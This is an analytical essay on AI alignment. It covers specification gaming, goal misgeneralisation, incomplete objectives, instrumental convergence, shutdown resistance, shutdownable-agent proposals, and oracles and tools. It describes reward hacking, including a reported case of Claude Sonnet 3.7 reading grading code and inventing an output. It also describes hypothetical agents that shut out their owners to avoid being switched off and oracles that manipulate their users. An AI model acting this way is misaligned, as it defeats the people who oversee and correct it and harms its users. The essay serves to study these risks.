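Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated measure in a way the designers did not want. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the boat found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that its score was on average 20% higher than human players'.

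DeepMind (2020) explains that the bonus for hitting targets changed which policy was best. Bonuses for progress can do this unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the system loses by going back whatever it gained by going forward, so a loop earns nothing. The same fix would work for the vacuum robot. If it lost one point for each unit of dirt it dumped, it would have no reason to dump any.

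Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

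Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that only cycled through three kinds of rightward move got it in 55.50% by running into it. The agent's small advantage may well come from dying or getting stuck less often. The researchers were promoting their own proprietary method, but their result for the ordinary agent agrees with the original experiment.

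The boat scored very well on its reward function, while the CoinRun agent scores badly on its own once the coin has moved. A better reward function would have kept the boat on course, but it could not have helped in CoinRun, because the designers already rewarded exactly what they wanted. More varied training did help the CoinRun agent, which went for the coin much more often when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

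It is doubtful whether the CoinRun agent had a goal in the sense of a ranking of outcomes that guides its choices. Its tendency to move right may be closer to a learned rule than to a preference. Its training used an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each situation will lead to. The critic gave its highest values to situations just left of the end wall, where the coin had always been. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been following the critic's ranking, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) also reports signs that the internal state of an agent trained on this game does not represent the coin.

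The usual definition, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), requires only that the system could do the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour there fits some other goal. The system need not represent that goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replace the expert with a bot that takes a wrong order, the agent follows the bot, although it can observe that its reward is negative. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Competence makes the result worse, as the fourth premise predicts, even though nobody has shown that this agent searches for anything while it acts.

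### Whether stronger search makes the results worse

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested the fourth premise by giving agents flawed rewards and varying their abilities. Larger models earned more of the stated reward but less of the true one. Longer training raised both at first, then reduced the true reward. Agents with finer control over their actions earned about the same stated reward but less true reward. Some of the drops in true reward were sudden, so a designer who tested a slightly weaker agent might have had no warning.

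Recent work on language models provides similar evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to summarise an article, but the file that should describe the task is empty and the grader checks only the format of the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and invented a summary. In four pairs of models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tasks between 32% and 170% more often than the version it came from. Some of the weaker versions could not get far enough in the harder settings to game anything, which makes their inclinations harder to judge. But this fits the premise well, because the premise is about what a more capable system can reach.

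Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models gamed the tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three, and each model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as the tasks got harder. This suggests that greater ability can either increase or reduce cheating, because a more capable system can find more loopholes but can also do more tasks honestly, and it gains less from a loophole in those tasks.

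### Leaving things out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an incomplete objective eventually does harm. In the paper's model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but a robot's objective refers to only *J* of them (*J* < *L*).

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and their total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four cannot sum to more than 100, which represents limits on attention and screen space. The robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The values below are made up to fit these rules, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

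| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement | 1 each | 5 each | 7.07 each |
| Diversity and well-being | 7 each | 5 each | 0 each |
| Robot's objective | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Person's utility | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the robot helps the person, because revenue and engagement were too low. Past the midpoint, each further gain in them is worth less to the person than the diversity and well-being lost. The robot has no reason to stop there, because its own objective is still rising. It reduces diversity only because doing so frees resources for the attributes in its objective.

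In this example the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. The main theorem is about cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. However low a level of utility we name, the robot will eventually push the person below it, provided at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. The theorem assumes that:

- the person always prefers more of every attribute;
- the attributes compete, so that after a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another;
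- any sufficiently large change to the world, in whatever direction, is either impossible or bad for the person;
- the objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

The third assumption holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it requires, as the person gets more of it. The last assumption excludes the handwritten reflex program, which collects two units of dirt and never gets near 500, but it does not exclude a trained reflex agent, because the theorem applies to any robot that fully optimises the objective, whatever its algorithm. The theorem also doesn't predict when the harm will start, so a robot might do useful work for a long time before it reaches the harmful part of its search.

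A small error in the objective is not necessarily safer than a large one. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final goal, where it gets a large reward followed by a long period with none. If the designer mistakenly gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent's best policy is to stay there forever.

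Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes will lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They compare two humanoid robots that know nothing about human preferences. One has an untrained neural network for a policy, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random function of what its cameras see, so it rearranges the world beyond recognition. The agent in their model knows how its environment works and always finds the best policy, which no real system does. They also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and still produce something valuable, but the right amount is hard to know in advance.

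Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other remedies work within their model. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute as it found it, so any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for the person. This is hard to arrange because the designer may not know which attributes were omitted. In the second, the person keeps updating the objective so that it always contains whatever matters most at the time. For this to work, the robot must waste nothing, not interfere with the updates, and change the world slowly enough for the person to react.

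### Machines that are unsure of their objective

In what Russell and Norvig call the "standard model", people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine optimises it. In the fourth edition of their textbook, they argue that this is probably the wrong model in the long run. They compare the designer to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, drink and family as a result. They also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want.

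Even chess is safe only while the machine cannot act beyond the board. A more capable machine whose only objective was to win might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent was thinking. In a laboratory, researchers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again, but they may be unable to undo what a system has done in the world. Russell and Norvig admit that nearly all the technical material in their book still belongs to the standard model.

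In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are. He describes this as an assistance game, in which a person knows how good each outcome is and a robot has to maximise that value without knowing it. The robot starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it sees what the person does and says.

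Suppose a cleaning robot finds some papers on the floor and estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish. Throwing away rubbish is worth 1 to the owner, and throwing away papers the owner wanted is worth −10. The robot can also ask the owner, which is worth −0.1 because it is annoying.

- Throwing the papers away is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average.
- Leaving them is worth 0.
- Asking first is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

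The robot asks, although nobody gave it a rule about papers. Russell reports that, under certain assumptions about the prior, a robot that solves an assistance game never leaves people worse off than they would be without it. Such a robot also generally avoids changing things whose value it does not know, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot.

The main objection is that such a machine can still have a wrongly stated objective, but the mistake is less obvious because it lies in the prior or in the assumptions about how people's actions reveal their preferences. The machine's behaviour depends on both, and a designer has to supply them. Russell concedes much of this. A robot that has no way to learn more acts exactly like a machine with one fixed objective, the average of the possibilities. In the example, it would leave the papers on the floor. If the prior had put the chance of rubbish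 at 99.5%, even a robot that could ask would have thrown the papers away without asking, because throwing them away is worth 0.945 on average and asking is worth 0.895. A robot that gave the owner's real preferences a probability of zero could never learn them.

People's choices are also unreliable evidence of what they want. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A robot that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, the robot needs an accurate account of how people make mistakes. It cannot get one from behaviour alone, because any behaviour could also come from someone with the opposite preferences who plans terribly. Preferences also change, and Russell warns that a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

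Despite these concessions, the proposal helps when designers know they are unsure about something. The robot that found the papers did better than one with a fixed objective would have, because its prior included the possibility that its owner wanted them. The proposal offers much less protection against what designers never thought of, because they may leave that out of the prior for the same reason they would have left it out of the objective.

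## Which agents have reasons to resist correction

A designer who notices that a robot has the wrong objective can usually switch the robot off and change its objective. This works less reliably if the robot has a reason to stay on.

Suppose the planning vacuum robot works in the house with children, where each clean square has a 10% chance of getting dirty before every step. The robot has 500 steps left, both squares are clean, and its owner is coming to switch it off for good. If the robot is switched off, the squares will earn about 18 more points, because each earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 on average. If it stays on, it can earn about 500 just by staying on one square and cleaning it whenever it gets dirty. If the robot can also close the door on its owner, doing so will earn it over 480 points more than letting the owner in. A planner that looks far enough ahead will therefore close the door,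 although nobody gave the robot a goal of protecting itself.

### The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues for self-protection using the example of a chess robot. The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on.

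*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. The chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions. For example, a system that had run out of money might agree to promote a marketer's products if it would otherwise probably be shut down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. He claimed that certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's intermediate goals as self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

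Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because he values his time more. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

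A version of the argument for shutdown therefore has to include the costs:

1. The agent ranks outcomes and chooses actions for the outcomes it expects.
2. It ranks what would happen after a shutdown below what would happen if it kept running.
3. It can predict the shutdown and what would follow.
4. It has some action available that makes the shutdown less likely.
5. By its own ranking, the gain from that action is greater than the cost.

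An agent that meets all five conditions does better by resisting than by letting the shutdown happen.

The first two conditions require preferences about something that a shutdown would change, such as the state of the floor. The second and fifth require a horizon beyond the shutdown, since the benefits of staying on come later. The third requires a world model that includes the agent itself. If the robot's model contained squares and dirt but no off switch, it would predict that it could go on cleaning whatever its owner did, and it would have no reason to close the door. The fourth requires the means to act, which the original vacuum robot lacked because moving and sucking don't affect the switch.

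These requirements overlap with a list of six traits that alignment researchers have used to describe goal-directed systems:

| Trait | Meaning | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Condition 3 |
| Planning | It considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Finding the action in condition 4 |
| Consequentialism | It judges plans by their outcomes | Condition 1 |
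| Scale | It cares about effects that are distant in space or time | Conditions 2 and 5 |
| Coherence | All its parts work towards the plan it judges best | Not strictly needed |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plans when circumstances change | Needed only if its first attempt fails |

A system can have each trait to a different degree. The list leaves out the means to act, which depend on what people connect the system to. It also describes how an agent pursues goals, not what those goals are, so an agent with all six traits might never resist anyone if its goal was to stay under human control.

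### A calculation with random preferences

If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we can ask how likely it is to prefer staying on. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent later choose any of *n* others. Let its utilities for all *n* + 1 outcomes be independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability.

Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent prefers shutdown only if that outcome is the favourite, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). It therefore prefers staying on with probability

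*n*/(*n* + 1).

This is 50% if staying on leads to only one outcome, 75% for three outcomes, 90% for nine and 99% for 99.

A larger number of possible outcomes gives the agent a reason to stay on only if it can choose among them later. If chance picked one of the *n* outcomes instead, with equal odds, the agent would compare shutdown with their average utility. For any symmetric distribution of utilities, it would then prefer staying on exactly half the time, however large *n* was.

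### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that does not depend on drawing rewards at random. They take any reward function in an environment with finitely many states and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among those states.

Suppose an agent can go to one of three rooms and stay there, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The four states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three-quarters of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the rewards are, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least as many assignments as entering it.

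"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. More options generally mean more power, and keeping options open is usually optimal, but seeking power is not always optimal. In one example, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move still has a two-thirds chance of being optimal, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

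The theorems are about optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the comparison of power to slightly suboptimal policies, but does not establish which policies training produces.

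"Most" here means most arrangements of rewards, and designers don't choose arrangements at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how we count states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there. In the simple calculation, an agent with nine outcomes outside Dreamland and 81 inside would stay out only 10% of the time. If this is right, we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally,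 counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

The second answer seems right. States should count separately only if the agent cares about the differences between them. The robot in the house with children cares about the floor, which is equally dirty in the 81 states where the robot is off. We can see without counting states that this robot has a reason to close the door, but only because we know its utility function.

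### Where the argument stops

Compilers and thermostats fail the first condition, because they have no ranking in which a shutdown could come out worse.

Reflex agents can still behave as if they were resisting correction. Suppose a computer selects the highest-scoring rules for the memoryless vacuum robot in a house where the owner often tries to switch it off, and the robot can perceive the owner at the door. Rules that include "if the owner is at the door, close it" will earn more points because they keep the robot running longer. The selected robot has no reason of its own to resist, and it will do nothing if the owner unplugs it from another room. A planner whose world model included plugs might prevent that too, even the first time. Learners without a world model, such as Q-learning programs, are closer to the reflex agent in this respect, because they must learn from experience that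 an action postpones shutdown.

An agent that ranks only its present actions also has no reason to resist. If it gets a point for sucking now and nothing for anything later, closing the door wastes a step. But if it counts future actions too, and wants to perform as many sucks as possible over its lifetime, it loses by being switched off, just as an agent that wants a clean floor does. An act-based agent that judges its actions by what its user wants now has no reason to shut the user out.

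Very short horizons help because resisting correction usually lowers an agent's reward now and raises it later. Turner and colleagues point out that when an agent cares only about the next state's reward, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, having more options beyond that state makes no difference. The vacuum robot with a horizon of one step would not close the door, because it would ignore the 500 points it could earn afterwards.

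But a short horizon is not enough if the agent can act quickly. Suppose that controlling its own power supply would earn an agent one extra point a second, that getting control costs five points, and that the agent counts only the next 60 seconds. If it takes an hour to get control, the attempt just costs the agent five points. If it takes ten seconds, the attempt earns 50 points and is worth 45 overall. In general, if *H* is the horizon, *t* the time needed to get control, *g* the gain per second and *c* the cost, trying is worthwhile when

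*g*(*H* − *t*) > *c*, provided *t* is less than *H*.

A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore needs to know how quickly the system could gain control, and a more capable system may gain it faster. This is a much bigger problem for an agent with a one-minute horizon than for one that considers only the immediate result of its next action. But even the second agent would resist correction if a single action could immediately bring a large enough gain.

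An agent whose preferences can be fully satisfied has no reason to resist correction once they are satisfied. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, since both would delay the milk. But it would have a reason to resist being switched off before it had delivered the milk.

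Whether the machine has a reason to resist after the delivery depends on its exact goal. Suppose it maximises the probability that it has delivered the milk, and is 99% sure that it has. It could still gain by staying on to check, or to fetch another quart in case the first was a mistake. If its goal is only to be at least 95% sure, it has nothing left to gain. It then has no reason to resist or to cooperate, so what it does depends on how it chooses among plans that all meet the goal.

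An agent could also rank shutdown highly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design that gives an agent negative rewards everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment then shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but useless for work.

### How much random desires can tell us

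Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. He assumes that we expect her to like every outcome equally, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes others. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions in a one-off decision. Gallow finds three biases, all weaker than Bostrom's list suggests.

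One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance, if her desires follow a normal distribution. In Gallow's example with three actions, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't obviously favour the items on Bostrom's list. For example, making herself more intelligent may leave more to chance, because she cannot predict what she would do afterwards.

Another bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one. The calculation is the same as for shutdown with *n* = 2, so if her desires for the three outcomes have identical distributions, she keeps them two-thirds of the time. This matters for correction because people often want to switch a system off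 to change its goals.

Sia's third bias is towards actions that leave her more choices later. Gallow warns that this is different from a bias towards survival. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

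The roulette case is a good counterexample to a general bias towards self-preservation, but it is unusual because safety in it means having no more choices. Normally, being switched off means having no more choices, so Gallow's third bias supports staying on. His argument that this bias doesn't support killing everyone is stronger. A world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents often force decisions on her. He also points out that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

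Critics of Gallow's argument reply that even odds between any two complete plans are compatible with strong convergence, because nearly all the best plans might begin with the same step, such as improving technology. Gallow accepts that an early action is more likely to be chosen if it appears in more plans, but notes that it may also be less likely to be chosen if it makes the future less predictable. He doesn't know which effect would be larger in a given case.

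*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. This may well be right about rationality, but what a particular machine does depends on how it compares plans. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, one agent avoided the user because it scored the results of a correction by its current reward function.

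A more basic objection is that real systems don't get their goals at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more possible sets of values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Likewise, he argues, a system that learns values in reasonably good training environments could reliably learn to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity.

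Thorstad supports this with an informal test of the language model GPT-4o. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if someone tried to stop it while it was acting on a goal. The observed behaviour of deployed systems is a better guide to that.

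The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast, but it doesn't rule out cases like the vacuum robot, whose goal wasn't chosen at random either. The designer chose a sensible goal, a clean floor, but that goal didn't include letting the owner in, so the robot had a reason to close the door. The relevant question is whether the goals that designers and training actually produce leave room for correction. Thorstad also mainly argues against a claim much stronger than that agents like this robot would resist correction, namely that a wide range of agents would pursue their goals to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

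### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces the use of the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. The vacuum robot that closes the door does not solve this problem because it blocks the mechanism. Neither does the agent that shuts itself down at once, because it is useless.

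In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Elliott Thornley shows why it is difficult to design an agent that will neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. He considers agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. He assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, that it plans by working backwards from its last choice, and that it does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results. Such an agent acts on its preferences between the results, so it will favour preventing shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and causing it if it prefers the result of being shut down.

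Thornley proposes removing the preference by giving agents preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent from start to finish, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent can prefer a clean floor to a dirty one when both trajectories last 500 steps or both last 1,000, but it has a preferential gap between any 500-step trajectory and any 1,000-step trajectory.

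Indifference would not be enough, because one extra point for the longer run would then give the robot a reason to secure it. With a gap, the extra point gives it no such reason.

Thornley argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Suppose the owner may switch the robot off halfway through a life of 1,000 steps. Closing the door makes shutdown much less likely but loses ten points' worth of cleaning.

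| Action | Points if it runs for 500 steps | Points if it runs for 1,000 steps | Chance of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 900 | 1,900 | 50% |
| Close the door | 890 | 1,890 | 99% |

An ordinary maximiser values leaving the door open at 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 1,900 = 1,400 points, and closing it at 0.01 × 890 + 0.99 × 1,890 = 1,880, so it closes the door. Thornley's agent ignores the last column. Leaving the door open scores ten points more for either length, so the agent leaves it open and gets on with cleaning.

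In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and his colleagues tested a way to train this behaviour in simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents could choose between shorter and longer runs, and they received less reward if they kept choosing the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively for each length and to choose between lengths at random.

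This shows that a reward function can produce the intended behaviour in a simple setting, but the agents may not have had preferential gaps, because an agent could also choose between lengths at random by following a learned rule. The CoinRun agent seemed to want the coin until the experimenters moved it, and an agent trained to be neutral about length in grid worlds might likewise stop being neutral in a different environment.

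Even an agent with exactly the preferences Thornley describes could interfere with a shutdown as a side effect. If closing the door also kept dirt out, doing so might raise the score for both lengths, and the agent would then close it. If closing the door took no time or resources and had no other effect, the agent would have no reason to close it or leave it open, and might close it at random. Thornley's proposal works best when resistance takes time or resources that the agent could spend on its task, as it usually does.

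The agent's neutrality makes it easy to switch off, but also careless about accidents that would end its run as shutdown does. It would not give up ten points to avoid such an accident. The proposal also covers other kinds of correction less fully than shutdown. If someone could change the robot's objective halfway through its run without altering the run's length, the robot could still rank the trajectories with and without the change, and it might close the door to keep its old objective. To prevent this, its owner would have to switch it off before changing the objective.

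## Oracles, tools and other systems built to lack goals

Thornley's proposal keeps an agent's preferences but limits what they cover. A more drastic approach is to build capable systems that have no preferences about the world, or no means of acting on them. Such a system would have no reason to close a door on its owner. But it may be hard to make one useful enough without it acquiring goals from training or from its users.

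### Bostrom's four kinds of system

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad objectives in the world. A tool is software not designed to pursue its own goals.

| Kind | What it perceives | What it ranks | What it can do |
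|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Questions, and data for answering them | Answers, by accuracy or some other score | Give an answer |
| Genie | A command and its surroundings | Outcomes, by how well they fulfil the command | Act until it has carried out the command |
| Sovereign | Its surroundings | Outcomes, by a lasting objective | Act indefinitely |
| Tool | A request and some data | Options to show the user | Calculate and display |

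In a house with a dirty floor, an oracle would tell the owner which room to clean first. A genie would clean the floor when told to, while a sovereign would keep the house clean for years using its own judgement. A tool would list cleaning plans with a score for each. The boundaries between these types are easy to cross. A genie told to keep the floor clean forever is close to a sovereign, and an oracle whose answers go straight to a robot's motors acts as a genie.

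Oracles have practical advantages. Their owners can isolate them from other machines, and some of their answers are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take years, for example, but multiplying them together to check the answer takes an instant.

An oracle with preferences about its future score could still cause trouble. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern summarises Bostrom's concern that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. Suppose an oracle gets a point for each correct answer and expects 100 more questions. It gets 60% of hard questions right and 99% of easy ones. If one discouraging answer would make its user switch from hard questions to easy ones, the oracle would lose at most one point on that answer and expect to gain 39 on the next 100 questions. An oracle that cares only about its score on the current question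 would not have this reason to discourage its user.

### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation now called MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it.

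According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then performs *A*, while a tool displays *A* with its likely effects and other actions that score well. If the calculation is a separate step in the code, a programmer can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display, and Karnofsky thinks this is possible for nearly all existing software. He argues that a tool has no motive to escape or to mislead anyone, unlike an oracle that has a utility function and that people try to keep in a box.

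Google Maps is a less obvious example of a system without preferences in the narrow sense, because it ranks arrival times and the ranking determines what it displays. Suppose a driver always takes the second route on the list. A system that chose its displays to get the driver home quickly would put the fastest route second, but Google Maps would still put it first. It ranks the routes, not the results of displaying them. It therefore fails the first condition of the argument about shutdown, which is that the system chooses its own actions for their expected outcomes.

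Karnofsky answers three objections:

- Some people expect powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and expect such a program to be an agent. He replies that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
- A tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replies that it can treat its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more.
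- Somebody may build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. He accepts that this could happen, but thinks such a person would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy is security against reckless people.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies a similar idea to whole economies. Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that perform particular tasks for people, in place of the single mind pursuing its own utility function that studies of superintelligence usually imagine. One service might design a bridge, another might check its strength and a third might estimate its cost, with each stopping when its task is done. Together, such services could do everything a general intelligence can, including developing new services. They could also supply agents, but Drexler does not think progress depends on them.

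Limiting each service doesn't necessarily limit the whole collection. The robot Herbert fetched drink cans although none of its behaviours contained a plan to do so, and a chain of bounded services could likewise pursue a goal that none of the services has. The proposal still has the advantage that people can inspect what one service passes to the next and stop the chain there. Drexler does not dismiss worries about agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

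### Plans that a tool might recommend

A tool that searches for plans can find harmful ones. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one of which is to kill everyone. The tool only displays this plan, so its user can reject it. Similarly, if the vacuum robot that got points for collecting dirt were a tool, it would recommend dumping dirt and sucking it up again, and its owner would presumably change the objective.

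This protection depends on the owner understanding the plan. If the display shows only "expected dirt collected: 500 units", the owner might approve the plan. Gwern reports Armstrong's objection that a summary may omit a drawback that matters to people or describe the plan in the most attractive way. A chess program can recommend a move based on billions of positions, more than any player could read.

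Asking the tool for a plan that its user will understand and accept can make matters worse. The tool then has to predict how the user will react to different explanations, and it may start to choose its words for their effects. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* describes a system asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that he will soon die in terrible pain, and predicts that he will commit suicide when he hears this. His suicide would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer fully meets the stated criterion. The essay replies that a tool should choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer, so that the report isn't a means of making a prediction come true. This is a good design rule, but the essay concedes that the more precisely one specifies such a tool, the less confident one can be that most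 powerful systems will be built that way.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for many goals would use every resource the user has, including the AI itself. A tool might therefore recommend that its user connect it to machinery and let it carry out the task. It could recommend this simply because the plan is the most efficient, even if it has no wish for power.

Nor does anyone have to wait for the recommendation. A user can turn a question-answerer into an agent with a short program:

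```
history = empty
at every step:
    add percept to history
    action = answer("What should I do next to reach this goal?", history)
    do action
```

The question-answerer itself doesn't need to change. The user's question supplies a goal, the loop supplies a memory, and the last line lets the system act. The combined system can satisfy every condition in the argument about shutdown, even if the question-answerer alone satisfies only some of them.

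### Why people build agents anyway

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents in the market because a person who approves each action slows the process down. Suppose a trading program takes one second to make a decision and a person takes another second to approve it. If engineers make the program 100 times faster, the whole process still takes 1.01 seconds, so it is less than twice as fast as before. Removing the person would now make it 101 times faster. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the program improves.

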